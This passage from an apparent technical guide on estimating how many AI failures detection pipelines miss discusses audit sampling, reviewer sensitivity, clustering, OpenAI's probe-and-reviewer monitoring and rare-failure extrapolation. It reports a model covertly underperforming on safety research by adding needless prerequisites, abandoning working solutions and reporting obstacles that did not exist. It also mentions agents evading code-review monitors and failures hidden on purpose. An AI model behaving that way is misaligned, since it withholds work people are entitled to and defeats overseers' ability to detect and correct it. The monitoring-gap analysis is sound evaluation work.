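In Zhang and colleagues' study of a coffee-ordering agent, the quality gate missed all 23 defects in one batch. In another batch, it caught two of the nine recurring problems that people identified, a recall of 22% (95% interval 6% to 55%). This recall leaves out one-off failures, because problems had to recur to count.

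The AI judge behind the gate wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs in a batch of 220 conversations, and 114 of them described trouble with the customer's cart or with confirming an order. The judge had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and it filed 113 of those 114 notes under brand voice. The gate, which did not use the judge's scores, had failed 121 of an older set of 381 conversations, all because the agent had stopped responding.

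Checking only whether the judge's notes mentioned known defects would have greatly overestimated the pipeline's recall. Planting defects and tracking them through to the gate's verdict would have revealed the problem. But the judge wrote notes on 57% of the conversations in that batch, so connecting the notes to the gate would have sent all of those conversations to reviewers.

The gate probably looks worse here than it would in ordinary use, because a program generated the conversations and favoured difficult situations where the gate was weakest, such as cancellations and complicated dietary requests. The percentages come from one agent and one judge, so they aren't suitable for correcting other companies' counts.

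### What OpenAI's random 5% can reveal

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's own AI agents. According to NDTV Profit, small classifiers called activation probes first check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. When the probes flag a case, an AI reviewer reads the recent messages, reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent examines whatever the reviewer finds suspicious.

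OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity the probes did not flag. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology outlet, it does this because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment.

A language model audits a random sample of the logs that the probes did not flag. Each failure it finds in the sample represents 20 among the unflagged logs. The sample is also likely to include at least one example of any kind of failure that the probes miss often enough. If the probes miss 60 instances of some new behaviour, the sample will include at least one about 95% of the time, but the chance falls to 14% if they miss only three.

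The estimate also depends on the reviewer recognising the failures it reads. Suppose the probes miss 1,000 failures and the reviewer would recognise 40% of them. A 5% sample would contain about 50, of which the reviewer would flag 20, and scaling up would give an estimate of 400. Nothing in the reviewer's output would show that this is 600 too low. If the reviewer recognised none, the estimate would be zero and the probes would seem to have missed nothing.

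The probes and the reviewer may share fewer misses than two AI judges that read the same transcript, since the probes use the model's internal activity, which the reviewer doesn't see. If the probes' errors are unrelated to the reviewer's, OpenAI can measure the reviewer's sensitivity on planted failures and divide the estimate by it. But the corrected estimate will still be too low if the failures the probes miss are also harder for the reviewer to catch.

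False alarms can push the estimate the other way. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of cases are violations, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. The investigating agent may remove many of these, but it is also a model and can make mistakes. To correct for both false alarms and misses, people need to read a sample of the cases the reviewer flagged and a sample of those it cleared. OpenAI's audits of its current internal traffic could serve this purpose if people read randomly chosen cases of both kinds.

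The 5% sample does not cover OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs or internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Those go straight to the reviewer without being screened by the probes, so the main unknown is what the reviewer misses. In December 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect.

### A combined estimate for the running example

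An evaluator can combine the results of several methods into one estimate for the log of 100,000 transcripts. Keeping the parts separate lets readers replace any figure they doubt.

People confirmed 300 failures in the pool. The audit that sampled by score suggests the pipeline missed about 200 more among the 4,000 near misses. The audit found no failures in its sample of the 95,000 low scorers, but the pipeline could have missed up to 950 there.

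The next step corrects for reviewers' misses, again using the radiologists' rates of 12% in the pool and 30% in the remainder. This adds 41 failures in the pool, raises the estimate for the near misses from 200 to 286, and raises the limit for the low scorers from 950 to 1,357.

| Step | Missed failures | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 300 confirmed in the pool | 0 or more | 100% at most |
| Add the near misses | 200 | 60% |
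| Add the limit for low scorers | 200–1,150 | 21–60% |
| Correct for reviewers' misses | 327–1,684 | 15–48% |

The limited evidence on people who review transcripts suggests that a 30% miss rate is plausible. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations. The first reported 15 defects and the second nine, with eight in common. An overlap estimate therefore puts the first reviewer's sensitivity at 89% (eight of the second's nine defects) and the second's at 53% (eight of the first's 15). Both figures are probably too high, because two people reading the same conversation are likely to overlook some of the same subtle defects.

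The ranges in the table are not confidence intervals. The lower counts of missed failures assume that the low scorers contain no failures, and the table ignores sampling error in the estimate for the near misses. With the exact limits from the section on sampling by score and the same correction for reviewers' misses, the pipeline could have missed up to about 2,150 failures. Recall could then be as low as 12%, and even this limit treats the reviewers' sensitivity as known.

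Most of the possible misses are low scorers that nobody has read, so further review should start there. If people read another 900 low scorers and again found no failures, the largest number of missed failures in the table would fall from 1,684 to about 670, and the lowest recall would rise from 15% to 31%. Reading 900 more near misses would probably turn up about 45 failures but would not change the limit for the low scorers.

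Readers will also want to know how many of the missed failures are severe. Suppose reviewers graded 60 of the 300 confirmed failures as severe, and one of the 15 failures the audit found among the near misses. If reviewers miss the same share of failures at each grade, the estimates are as follows.

| Grade | Confirmed | Missed, if low scorers contain none | Missed, at the limit for low scorers | Recall |
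|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 60 | 27 | 1,384 | 4–69% |
| Mild | 240 | 299 | 1,657 | 13–44% |
| Both | 300 | 327 | 1,684 | 15–48% |

The limit of 1,357 for the low scorers applies in full to each grade, because an audit that finds no failures has also found no severe ones. The evaluator has only 60 severe failures to compare with that limit, so recall for severe failures is the least certain figure in the table, although it is probably the one that matters most to someone deciding whether to release the model.

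Few evaluators would believe that 1,357 severe failures were among the low-scoring transcripts. If they have good reasons to doubt it, they can test those reasons directly. They could plant severe failures and count how many score below the cutoff. They could also search all 95,000 low-scoring transcripts for commands that certain severe failures require, such as a command to delete a database, or compare the transcripts with outside records. For its most sensitive work, OpenAI checks agents' conversations against network logs. Each of these checks lowers the upper limit on missed failures only for the kinds of failure it can detect.

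### Audits that read many runs of the same task

The limits above assume that auditors draw transcripts one at a time from each score group. But evaluators usually run each task several times, and an auditor who has just spent an hour understanding a task may sensibly want to read all of its runs. The Cybench example in the guide by Dubois and colleagues, for instance, has ten runs of each of 40 tasks.

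However, runs of the same task tend to fail together, for instance because the answer to that task is online, so the tenth run adds less information than the first. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strongly runs of the same task resemble each other. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if every task's runs either all fail or all succeed.

Suppose auditors read m runs of each task. If σ² is the variance of one verdict, each pair of runs from the same task has a covariance of ρσ². The number of failures found in that task then has

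variance = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent runs would have a variance of mσ². The factor in square brackets, called the design effect, is therefore the amount by which clustering inflates the variance. Dividing the number of transcripts by it gives the equivalent number of independent ones:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The design effect formula is the same one used earlier to convert a number of correlated AI judges into an equivalent number of independent ones. If auditors choose 60 tasks at random from the remainder and read ten runs of each, and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 600 transcripts then provide as much information as about 162 independently chosen ones. If none of them is a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1,800 missed failures instead of 495, and the guaranteed recall falls from 38% to 14%.

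Counting tasks confirms the result. Suppose the remainder consists of 9,900 tasks with ten runs each, and every affected task has about 3.7 failures, which corresponds to the same correlation of 0.3. Then 1,800 failures would be spread over about 490 tasks, and a random sample of 60 tasks would include none of them about 5% of the time. This is close to the worst case for that correlation. If tasks' failure rates instead followed a Beta distribution with the same correlation, the limit would be about 1,100 failures.

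Reading one run from each of 600 tasks avoids most of the loss but requires learning 600 tasks. A simple random sample of transcripts also needs no correction to count failures in the stored log, even if the failures are heavily clustered. The hypergeometric formula holds for any arrangement of failures, as long as every set of 600 transcripts is equally likely to be chosen.

Clustering matters again if the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about new tasks. With 40 tasks and a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same task, even an unlimited number of runs provides no more information than 40 / 0.3, or about 133, independent runs. The evaluator cannot estimate the correlation from an audit that finds no failures. They can check how often runs of the same task fail together in the pool, but lower-scoring failures may cluster differently.

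Failures can cluster by user as well. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion that Transluce found, possibly because that user's sessions had explicit rules about code review for the agents to break. The usual formula for 160 cases in 8,600 sessions gives an interval of about 1.6% to 2.2%. That interval is much too narrow, because a sample without this user could have given a rate near 1%.

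### How AI failures differ from earthquakes and lenses

Seismologists and astronomers correct their catalogues for missed events using measured quantities that strongly affect detection, such as magnitude or Einstein radius. AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent. Severity, the obvious candidate, may predict detection poorly, because an agent can delete a database with one line in a very long transcript.

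A better measure may be how much of a transcript a reader must compare to see the failure. Zhang and colleagues found that their judge did worse as this amount increased.

| Example of a failure | What a reader must compare | How often the judge caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in the wrong language | One turn | Sometimes |
| Adding an item the customer never ordered | Several turns | Seldom |
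| Losing track of which proposal the customer meant | The whole conversation | Almost never |

These are rough ratings of one system, and they have exceptions. The judge seldom caught a wrong price, even though it appears in a single turn, because recognising it meant checking the cart. Still, evaluators could grade planted cases on this scale and measure recall at each level, as astronomers do with signal strength. The resulting curve would probably be more useful than one based on severity.

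Failures by omission are harder to place on any scale because the evidence is something the agent did not do. A November 2026 OpenAI report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, gives an example. Researchers noticed the model adding needless prerequisites to safety research, abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

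OpenAI confirmed the pattern by giving the model matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the task appeared to be safety research, and about 16% when it appeared to be capabilities work. Even a random audit could easily have missed this difference, because someone reading one weak attempt can't know that the model would have done better if the task had been described differently. Transluce had a related difficulty, and decided not to measure behaviours such as laziness because it was hard to prove that an agent had neglected to do something.

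Unlike seismologists, evaluators may test a new model every few months, often with a new judge, so both the failures and the chance of detecting them can change at once. According to Mowshowitz, the underperformance did not appear in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to revalidate the whole scanner whenever they change the model behind it.

Without that step, comparisons over time can be badly wrong. Suppose an evaluator confirms 300 failures with a recall of 60%, then changes both the tested model and the judge and confirms 200 with a recall of 30%. The confirmed count has fallen by a third even though the true number has risen from 500 to about 670. Running the new judge on the old log would show how much of the change comes from the judge.

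An AI system may also hide some failures on purpose. Recall measured on accidental failures could then overestimate recall on the hidden ones.

### Failures too rare to appear in the log

If a model fails once in 100,000 runs, a log of 100,000 transcripts has a 37% chance of containing no failures. An evaluator who finds none, even with perfect recall, knows only that the rate is probably below three in 100,000. To find very rare failures, OpenAI uses AI agents that alter tasks and adapt to the model's responses until it misbehaves. This can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

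Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), the method Reichherzer and colleagues use to make failures common on purpose, can estimate the failure rate itself. It applies when developers have trained a model to avoid some failure and still have the version from before that training. The software compares the two versions' probabilities for each possible next token and exaggerates the difference toward the older version. The setting α controls the strength of this shift, with −1 giving the new version and 0 the old one. At higher values, the failure becomes common enough to count in a small sample.

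The next step is to choose a value of α where failures are common but the logarithm of the failure rate still changes in roughly a straight line. ALE does this without labels, by measuring how far the altered model's outputs have moved from the old version's. The researchers then label about 1,000 outputs at the chosen value, α*. The share that fail gives the rate there, and the token probabilities of those failures give the slope of the line. They can then extend the line back to the real model:

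estimated rate = rate at α* × exp[slope × (α − α*)]

Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 of these estimates against direct counts of failures, some as rare as a few in 100,000, and 37 were within a factor of three. This accuracy is impressive because counting such rare failures directly can take hundreds of thousands of outputs. The worst estimates were about eight times too low and five times too high, both for longer pieces of code. The estimates depend on the line staying straight beyond the measured range, as do extrapolations of the Gutenberg–Richter law.

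The tests covered only versions of one small model, Qwen3-8B, writing short code in response to fixed prompts. ALE also requires the token probabilities of both versions, which outside evaluators of a commercial model often lack. It estimates the rate of a failure that someone has already defined precisely, so it cannot replace a search for unfamiliar failures.

### What a report should state

Readers can judge the recall of a search if the report gives the following information.

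- What counts as a failure, how reviewers settled borderline cases, and whether the totals count transcripts, separate defects or recurring patterns. Zhang and colleagues keep their figures for these units apart, because two of nine patterns and none of 23 defects do not combine into one recall.
- The number of transcripts, tasks, runs per task and users in the log, and anything the evaluator removed before scoring.
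- The cutoff, the exact versions of the classifier and its prompt, and any changes since the last validation.
- The number of confirmed failures, described as a minimum.
- How people selected the unflagged transcripts they read, how many they read from each score group, and how many failures they found, including zeros. If they read none, the report should say that recall is unknown.
- The estimated number of missed failures, its upper limit and the recall that follows from each. For the running example, this could read: "We confirmed 300 failures and estimate that we missed at least 330 more. We cannot rule out 2,150 missed failures, so recall could be as low as 12%."
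- The same figures for severe failures alone.
- The effective sample size, if some transcripts had a higher chance of selection than others or if auditors read several runs of the same task.
- The reviewers' sensitivity and false positive rate, how the evaluator measured them, and whether reviewers could see the classifier's scores.
- Any assumption that the data cannot test, such as that two detectors err independently or that planted failures are as hard to find as real ones, with the estimate under a less favourable assumption.
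- The kinds of failure that the search could not have detected, such as omissions or misconduct spread over several transcripts.
- Whether the figures describe only this log or also predict failures in future use, and what the prediction assumes about tasks, users and models.
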